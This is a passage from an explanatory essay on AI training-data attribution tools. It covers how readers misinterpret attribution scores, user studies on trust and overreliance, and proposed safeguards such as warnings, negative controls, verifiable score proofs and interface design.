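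| | Random | 2.7 | 17% |
| 76% | None | 2.6 | 11% |
| | Faithful | 2.6 | 12% |
| | Random | 2.2 | 13% |
| 3% | None | 2.0 | 9% |
| | Faithful | 1.9 | 7% |
| | Random | 2.0 | 7% |

With the best classifier, both kinds of highlighting lowered the trust that people reported in a questionnaire. Yet people who saw faithful highlighting accepted six times as many wrong verdicts as people who saw no highlighting. The questionnaire alone would have suggested that explanations made people more cautious.

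The figures for accepted mistakes come from very few cases. The study had 286 usable participants, about 32 per group, and the best classifier usually got only one of a participant's 15 tweets wrong. So 36 percent is at most a dozen people, and 6 percent is about two. The difference was statistically significant, but Papenmeier and colleagues call the results of this measure ambiguous and want further research to validate it.

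Faithful highlighting also had a benefit, as people who saw it corrected 32 percent of their initial mistakes to match the best classifier, compared with 26 percent for people who saw no highlighting. If we take these figures at face value, the highlighting led to 0.06 more corrections per initial mistake and 0.30 more errors per wrong verdict. Someone who saw one wrong verdict would need to have made five initial mistakes for the extra corrections to offset the extra errors.

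Highlighting did not persuade people to trust the classifier that was nearly always wrong. This is reassuring for tasks like this one, where anyone can read a tweet and form an opinion about it. The result is weaker evidence about attribution, because the lawyer can't tell by reading an article whether a model learned from it.

More accurate attribution scores might not protect readers either, since faithful highlighting led people to accept more wrong verdicts than random highlighting did. Even a correct influence score could make the lawyer more certain that the model had copied an article, though the score cannot show copying.

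### When explanations lower trust, change nothing or help

Several results show that explanations don't always make people more trusting. Li and Aral gave one group a short text about how Google's AI search works, including its strengths and weaknesses. The text made no difference to trust on average, but it raised trust among people who had never used generative AI.

Another group in the same experiment saw coloured highlighting. Green marked statements for which Google had supposedly found similar content, and orange marked statements for which it had supposedly found different content or none. The highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points on average. Answers with only orange scored 0.34 points lower than answers with both colours. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, nearly all of the drop came from the orange-only answers. Highlighting therefore does not always make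 an answer more convincing. But OLMoTrace marks only the matches it finds, so it has no equivalent of the orange highlighting.

Kaur and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which seeing how a model worked did not make people more willing to follow its predictions, but too much detail made them worse at noticing its mistakes, apparently because they could not take it all in. As in the experiment with tweets, people's general trust did not match their ability to catch mistakes.

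The critical review *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that the evidence contradicts the claim that explanations help people trust AI the right amount. It concludes that explanations have mostly helped developers debug, but do not serve even developers well. It also objects that explanation methods often highlight "suppressor variables", inputs that are unrelated to what the model predicts but still improve the prediction.

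Suppose a model estimates how much flour is in a bowl from the reading on a kitchen scale and the weight of the empty bowl. The model needs to subtract the bowl's weight from the reading, even though that weight is unrelated to the amount of flour. An accurate explanation would give the bowl's weight a large negative score, and a reader might wrongly conclude that heavier bowls contain less flour. Influential training examples can mislead readers in a similar way, as when a sentence about Bulgaria helps a model answer a question about Korea.

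Explanations sometimes help people catch errors. In one of the studies of training examples, showing people similar examples with their correct answers reduced overreliance. In Kaur and colleagues' survey, some data scientists used the charts as intended and argued against deploying the model. People read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP charts and with less mental effort. People with GAM charts were also more sceptical of the model when the researchers had rearranged the names.

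In these cases, people could compare the explanation with something they already knew. A data scientist knows that nothing special happens to most people's incomes at 38, so a jump at that age is suspicious. But few readers of an attribution list know what a suspicious pattern of influence looks like.

Readers with more at stake might examine explanations more carefully. Papenmeier and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by Langer and colleagues in which people were more likely to agree to a request if it came with a reason, even a meaningless one. When agreeing had more serious consequences, people distinguished good reasons from meaningless ones. Participants in the experiments by Ding and by Li and Aral received about two dollars each and lost nothing by trusting a bad answer. A lawyer preparing a claim would probably be more careful, though an attribution list contains little that the lawyer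 could check.

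## Safeguards: warnings, controls, interface design and training

Developers of attribution tools could give the lawyer more to check, or at least state plainly what the lawyer cannot conclude from a score. Researchers have proposed both kinds of safeguard and tested a few on people taking advice from an AI system, but apparently none on people reading attribution scores.

### Warnings

Three papers from 2026 present new attribution methods, and each warns against a different misreading of the scores. *GRASP* (Min, Chen and Li, 2026) presents a method for predicting how a language model would change if developers trained it on a different set of texts. It cautions that scores are approximations and not "definitive evidence" that a single document caused a model's behaviour. It asks people who use attribution in decisions about data to report the uncertainty, the results of negative controls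 and the ways the method can fail.

Their own results support the caution, because the method did worse as the question came closer to being about a single document. On a science test, the rank correlation between predicted and real effects was 0.50 when they removed half of the training texts, but 0.21 when they removed 1 percent.

Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026), in *DataDignity*, are more worried that readers will take "this document supports the answer" to mean "this document caused it". They offer their method as an aid for human reviewers, not as a way to assign legal or causal responsibility. They had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that do not exist, then trained nine open-weight models on them, so they knew which article contained the answer to each question. The best method put a correct document in its top ten for 77 percent of plainly worded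 questions but only 18 percent of indirectly worded ones, so a reviewer relying on it would still miss many sources.

Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026) give the warning that best fits the illustrator and the publisher. In *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, they write that scores alone "do not establish copying or entitlement to compensation" and that people should consider them alongside independent evidence. The faster of their two methods finds influential training images in milliseconds, less time than the model takes to generate a picture. A website could therefore list these images beside every generated picture, but visitors would see the warning only if the site's owners repeated it.

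Warnings may not reach non-expert users. The *DataDignity* warning is in an appendix, and Ai2's press release for OLMoTrace left out the warning that appears in the tool's paper. For users to see a warning, a tool's developers would have to put it on the results page, next to the scores.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a warning of this kind on advice from GPT-4o. They recruited 400 people to answer two hard logic questions and estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. Participants answered alone, read the advice and answered again. Good and bad advice were about equally common. For one group, each piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it.

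The researchers divided the share of good advice that people followed by the share of bad advice they followed. If people follow 60 percent of the good advice and 40 percent of the bad, the ratio is 1.5. A warning that halves both figures leaves the ratio at 1.5, because it makes people more suspicious but no better at telling good advice from bad. The reminder significantly improved the ratio for the logic questions but not for the jars.

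Each participant answered only four questions, and Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a fixed warning over time. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) reports a much smaller survey of 52 people, some of whom even took a disclaimer as a sign of honesty.

A reminder to verify helped people with a logic puzzle because they could work through it again. It would help the lawyer less, since the lawyer cannot retrain the model to check the score. A warning that names the mistake might be more useful, for example "This score does not show that the model copied the article." Stable Attribution's makers warned only about accuracy. We don't yet know whether a more specific warning would work better.

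### Retraining and comparing methods

The most direct check on a ranking is to remove the highest-ranked examples and retrain the model. Liu and colleagues did this with image generators. They generated a set of pictures, found the highest-ranked 2 percent of training images for each one, removed all of these images together and retrained from scratch. They then generated the pictures again from the same random noise. For comparison, they repeated the process but removed an equal number of images chosen at random.

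The random removal matters because training on less data could change the pictures anyway. The researchers' score is 0.5 if a method does no better than random removal and 1 if its removals always change the pictures more. For a model trained on paintings, their slower method scored 0.89, while choosing the most similar images with CLIP scored 0.59. If a website used CLIP and described the results as "influential images", this test would barely support the claim.

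Removing many images at once removes any duplicates that rank near the top together, but it cannot show that the first image on the list mattered by itself. The test also requires the training data and enough computing power to retrain the model, so most people with a downloaded model could run it only on their own fine-tuning.

Comparing several methods takes much less computation. To guard against the selective reporting that Schoenegger and Roth describe, users would have to choose the methods before seeing any results and report every list. They should also choose methods that use different kinds of information. If keyword search and an embedding model both rank an article first, that mostly confirms the article resembles the answer. Agreement between keyword search and an influence function is more informative, but both methods can rank an article highly even if the model never saw it.

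### A negative control, worked through

A negative control addresses the belief that a high score shows the model trained on a text. Min and colleagues recommend negative controls but don't give readers a procedure. The following example uses hypothetical numbers.

The publisher's programmer scores 10,000 of the publisher's articles for one of the chatbot's answers. The programmer then collects 100 other sets of 10,000 articles that the model cannot have seen, such as articles written after its training ended, and scores each set for the same answer with the same method and settings. In 7 of the 100 sets, the highest score is at least as high as the highest score among the publisher's articles.

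Statisticians usually count the original set as one more run, which gives (7 + 1)/(100 + 1), or about 8 percent. If the publisher's articles were just another set the model had never seen, a top score this high would turn up about 8 percent of the time, which is above the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. With only 100 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 14 percent, so the programmer would need more runs to be sure which side of the threshold it falls on.

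The control sets must be as large as the publisher's set because the highest score tends to rise with the number of articles, just as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest person in a village. If 7 percent of sets of 10,000 contain an article that reaches the score, each article has a chance of about 7 in a million. Assuming that the articles' scores are independent, other set sizes would give these results:

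| Articles in each control set | Sets out of 100 expected to reach the score |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.7 |
| 10,000 | 7 |
| 100,000 | 52 |

With control sets of 1,000 articles, the programmer would probably find no score as high as the publisher's and wrongly conclude that the publisher's score was remarkable. Each control run must also repeat any other search for a high score. If the programmer tried 20 of the chatbot's answers and kept the one with the highest score, every control run must do the same.

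The control articles must also resemble the publisher's in subject, length and style. If the answer is about pensions and only the publisher's set covers pensions, that set could score higher even if the model wasn't trained on any of it. Articles written later are convenient controls, but they don't match perfectly because they cover later events. Some may also quote older text that was in the training data.

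A result of 7 in 100 doesn't show that the model never trained on the articles, since the method may be too weak to detect training. A result of 0 in 100 would be good evidence that something sets the publisher's articles apart, and if the sets were well matched, training would be a plausible explanation. But it would not show that the top article changed the answer, supports it or was copied.

Readers could also misread the control. "Beaten in only 7 of 100 runs" means that unseen sets score this high 7 percent of the time. People commonly misread such figures, in this case as a 93 percent chance that the model trained on the articles. To calculate that chance, the lawyer would also need to know how likely it was beforehand that the model had trained on them, and how often sets that were in the training data score this high.

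A determined amateur could afford to run the control. Preparing a million control articles for scoring would take about 31 hours on a high-end data-centre processor. This estimate uses the speed reported for OLMo in the LoRIF paper and assumes that the articles are as long as OLMo's fine-tuning examples.

### Checking scores that someone else calculated

Often the developer will calculate the scores, perhaps to divide payments among writers, and the writers must decide whether to trust the scores. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel, 2025) proposes a way for someone with little computing power to check scores calculated by someone with much more.

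Karchmer and colleagues explain why the writers can't verify the scores just by retraining the model on a few random parts of the data and checking how well the scores predict the results. Suppose the developer halves every score to halve the payments. The predictions get worse but may still look acceptable. If the average squared error is 0.22, the writers can't tell whether that is the lowest possible error or whether unaltered scores would have had an error of 0.022.

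The researchers therefore compare the error with the lowest error that any set of scores could achieve. An existing algorithm can estimate this minimum without finding the best scores, but it needs many retrained models, which the protocol requires the developer to train.

To check a developer's attribution scores, a verifier first sends the developer a long list of random subsets of the training data, each with a random seed so that any training run can be repeated exactly. The verifier secretly marks some of these runs for checking. The developer trains a model on each subset and returns the models with the scores. The verifier then repeats the marked runs and rejects everything if any model differs from the developer's. If they all match, the verifier uses the developer's models to estimate the error of the scores and the lowest possible error, and accepts the scores if the two are close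 enough.

Cheating is risky because the developer doesn't know which runs the writers will repeat. If the developer faked 5 percent of the models and the writers checked 60, the chance that they would miss every fake is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5 percent. The researchers prove that the estimate still works if a few fakes go undetected.

The paper's main result is that the number of models the writers must train does not depend on the size of the dataset. It does depend on precision, and making the permitted gap ten times smaller requires about a hundred times as many models. Training even one large chatbot would cost far more than most writers could afford. The writers also need the full training data, so the protocol would not help the publisher with a model whose data are secret.

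The check also doesn't prevent readers from misinterpreting honestly computed scores. In the earlier case of two identical photographs, either one is enough for the model to produce the picture. Suppose that each random part of the data includes each photograph half the time. The scores that best predict whether the picture appears are then 0.5 for each photograph, and the check would correctly accept them. But a photographer would be wrong to read 0.5 as the effect of removing one photograph from the full data, because removing either one alone changes nothing.

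### What the results page could show

The simplest improvement to a results page would be an accurate label. A page that lists matches by wording or appearance could use the heading "similar text" or "similar images", with no mention of sources or contributors. An influence tool could use "texts estimated to have affected this answer" and add that these texts may not contain the answer. These labels would address confusion between the four questions people bring to attribution, but a visitor who expects to learn where an answer came from might still read "similar" as "source".

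Jacovi and colleagues want explanations to state everything that readers would otherwise fill in themselves. An attribution tool would therefore also have to state what the model learned from each influential example, which nobody can yet do reliably for most neural networks.

Jacovi and colleagues also propose letting people test their interpretation by querying the system. This is difficult with attribution, since the obvious test is to retrain the model. The "anti-documents" that Li and colleagues created in *DataDignity* might allow a test that takes less computation. These keep an article's subject, style and much of its wording but omit or change the facts that answer the questions. Similarly, a tool could let the lawyer delete the crucial fact from the top article and score it again. If the score hardly changed, it did not depend much on that fact. The article might still have influenced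 the answer in another way, so the test checks only whether the score reflects support. Jacovi and colleagues' proposal is theoretical, and using anti-documents this way is untested.

Visible contradictions may also help. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations made participants rely more on a language model's answers, both correct and incorrect. They relied less on incorrect answers when the explanations were inconsistent or the answers came with sources. This result is more encouraging for source links than those of Ding and of Li and Aral, who measured trust instead of reliance. An attribution tool could show two methods' lists side by side, making any disagreement as easy to see as a contradiction in an explanation.

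Showing uncertainty well is difficult. Bo and colleagues highlighted words in the chatbot's advice that the model had given a low probability. On the logic questions, this helped people resist bad advice, but they also tended to follow less of the good advice. They also rated the advice less favourably. For attribution, a percentage beside each document would be useful only if it were calibrated, so that about 70 percent of the documents marked "70 percent" really were sources. Li and colleagues leave this calibration to future work. Researchers could measure it on the invented articles, though it might not carry over to real ones.

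Tools should also be able to display "no clear source found". Developers could set the threshold with negative controls and name a source only if its score exceeds the highest score in at least 95 percent of control sets. In the hypothetical example, the publisher's programmer would then see no name. However, a strict threshold hides real sources along with false ones, so the message must not read "no source". Benchmarks would have to change too. *DataDignity* measures how often a method finds the right article, so giving no answer would count as a failure.

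### Tutorials, counter-arguments and pauses

Developers could try to prepare the reader instead of changing the page. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested a short tutorial with 249 people who answered logic questions with advice from an AI system. The advice was right two-thirds of the time. Everyone answered six questions, then four more, then another six. For the middle four, about half of the participants were told the correct answers and why any mistakes they had made were wrong.

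Among people who had first misjudged their own score, the average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14 after the tutorial, but overall they did not use the advice significantly better. Those who had overrated themselves seemed to improve a little, while accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55 among those who had underrated themselves. The researchers suggest that learning how well they had done may have made the underraters feel superior to the AI system.

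Luck may be a simpler explanation, because the researchers sorted people into these groups by their results on the first six questions. People who did better than they thought may have been partly lucky, so their accuracy would probably have fallen later even without a tutorial. The same effect would make people who overrated themselves appear to improve. Comparing all participants on the last six questions avoids this problem, and that comparison showed no significant effect of the tutorial.

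An attribution tutorial would instead have to teach what a score means and when it fails. He et al. describe an earlier experiment closer to this, in which a brief lesson on how a model's performance can differ between kinds of data reduced overreliance on the model in unfamiliar cases. A comparable lesson could show users a neat ranking of articles and then reveal that none of them was in the model's training data.

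Other researchers have tried to make people think before they accept advice. He and colleagues summarise a study by Buçinca and colleagues that tested three ways to do this. People had to ask for the AI's advice, make their own decision before seeing it, or wait for it. These methods reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did.

An attribution tool could similarly hide its ranking until the lawyer had read the articles and noted which ones contained the disputed passage. This would help with judging support and copying, which people can do by reading, but not with judging influence. The lawyer's first impression might strengthen the habit of judging influence by resemblance.

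The effect of friction may depend on how much someone already trusts the system. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked members of the public to answer science questions and doctors to make diagnoses, both with simulated AI advice. After each of 30 problems, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 percent otherwise.

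The researchers then showed people reasons why the advice might be wrong, but only when their trust was above 8. This reduced overreliance at those moments by 10 to 23 percent. Making people wait ten seconds when their trust was high also helped. Showing the counter-arguments every time was less effective, and with an overconfident AI system it left highly trusting people worse off than showing none. Reasons in favour of the advice helped people with low trust, but doctors made less accurate decisions when they saw such reasons every time.

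A tool could use a negative control as a counter-argument to an attribution list, for example by showing the message "An article that the model never saw scored higher than this one." But the tool would need to detect when a reader was too trusting. Srinivasan and Thomason could not reliably infer trust from people's behaviour, so they had to keep asking participants about it. Their participants could also adjust their trust as they learned the right answers, whereas readers of attribution scores almost never learn whether an attribution was correct. Their trust therefore depends little on how well the tool performs.

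Adding friction also slows people down. Bo and colleagues gave people the chatbot's reasoning without its final answer, so that they had to work out the answer themselves. These participants resisted more bad advice but took significantly longer, and in the jar task they also ignored more good advice by one measure. The doctor who told Nguyen and colleagues that a back-and-forth with a system was unrealistic would probably abandon such a tool.

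### What developers and model hubs could disclose

Many bad attributions begin with the wrong dataset. Better documentation could fix this, but a warning label or a pause can't. Each kind of documentation lets users check different things.

A model card could list the base model the developer started from, the other data used in fine-tuning and the date the training data end. The end date would be especially useful for negative controls, because the model cannot have seen articles published after it. Users could not tell from the date whether any particular earlier article was in the data.

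A downloadable dataset is far more useful. The publisher could search the data for its own articles, score the right texts and, with enough computing power, retrain a small model without some of them. For models adapted from others, the hub could link each one to the training data of every earlier model it was built from and mark where data is missing.

The training-data summary required by the European Union's AI Act falls between the two. If a summary named the publisher's website as a source, the publisher would know that the developer had collected text from it, which a ranking cannot show, but not which articles to score. If the summary did not name the site, copies of its articles might still have reached the model through other websites.

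Attribution libraries could show this documentation with the results. Bergson's developers, for example, could add a line to the settings file where users state whether the model trained on the dataset ("yes", "no" or "unknown"), and print the answer above every ranking. An "unknown" at the top of the programmer's list would have warned the lawyer about the list's most serious weakness. Users could delete the line or answer it wrongly, but they would at least have had to consider the question.

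Readers could not tell from any of this documentation whether an article affected an answer. The documentation might even lead them to infer too much, because someone who has confirmed that an article was in the training data may find it easier to believe that the model used it.

### Whether to restrict access

A more drastic safeguard would be to withhold scores, or the texts behind them, from the public. The strongest reason to do so is privacy. Min and colleagues warn that publishing influential examples or detailed score tables can expose sensitive text and help outsiders work out what was in the training data. They want anyone who releases such material to respect the datasets' licences and privacy limits.

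Revealing what was in the training data can put private individuals at risk, but the public sometimes needs that information. A publisher, for example, wants to find out whether its articles were included, and the developer may prefer that it didn't. Tools could reduce the risk to individuals without hiding everything by removing personal details from displayed documents or by publishing scores only for broad categories of text, though category scores wouldn't help a writer asking about one novel.

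Restricting the software to prevent misreading would be much harder to justify. The libraries are already public, and anyone with a copy could keep using them. Developers could still produce their own scores with whichever method suited them, while writers would lose the means to challenge the results. Karchmer and colleagues designed their protocol because a few powerful organisations already carry out attribution, and everyone else has little reason to trust it.

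Public access has also helped people find mistakes. Users of OLMoTrace showed that some of the documents it returned had nothing to do with the answers. They could check this because Ai2 let them read the documents instead of showing only a score.
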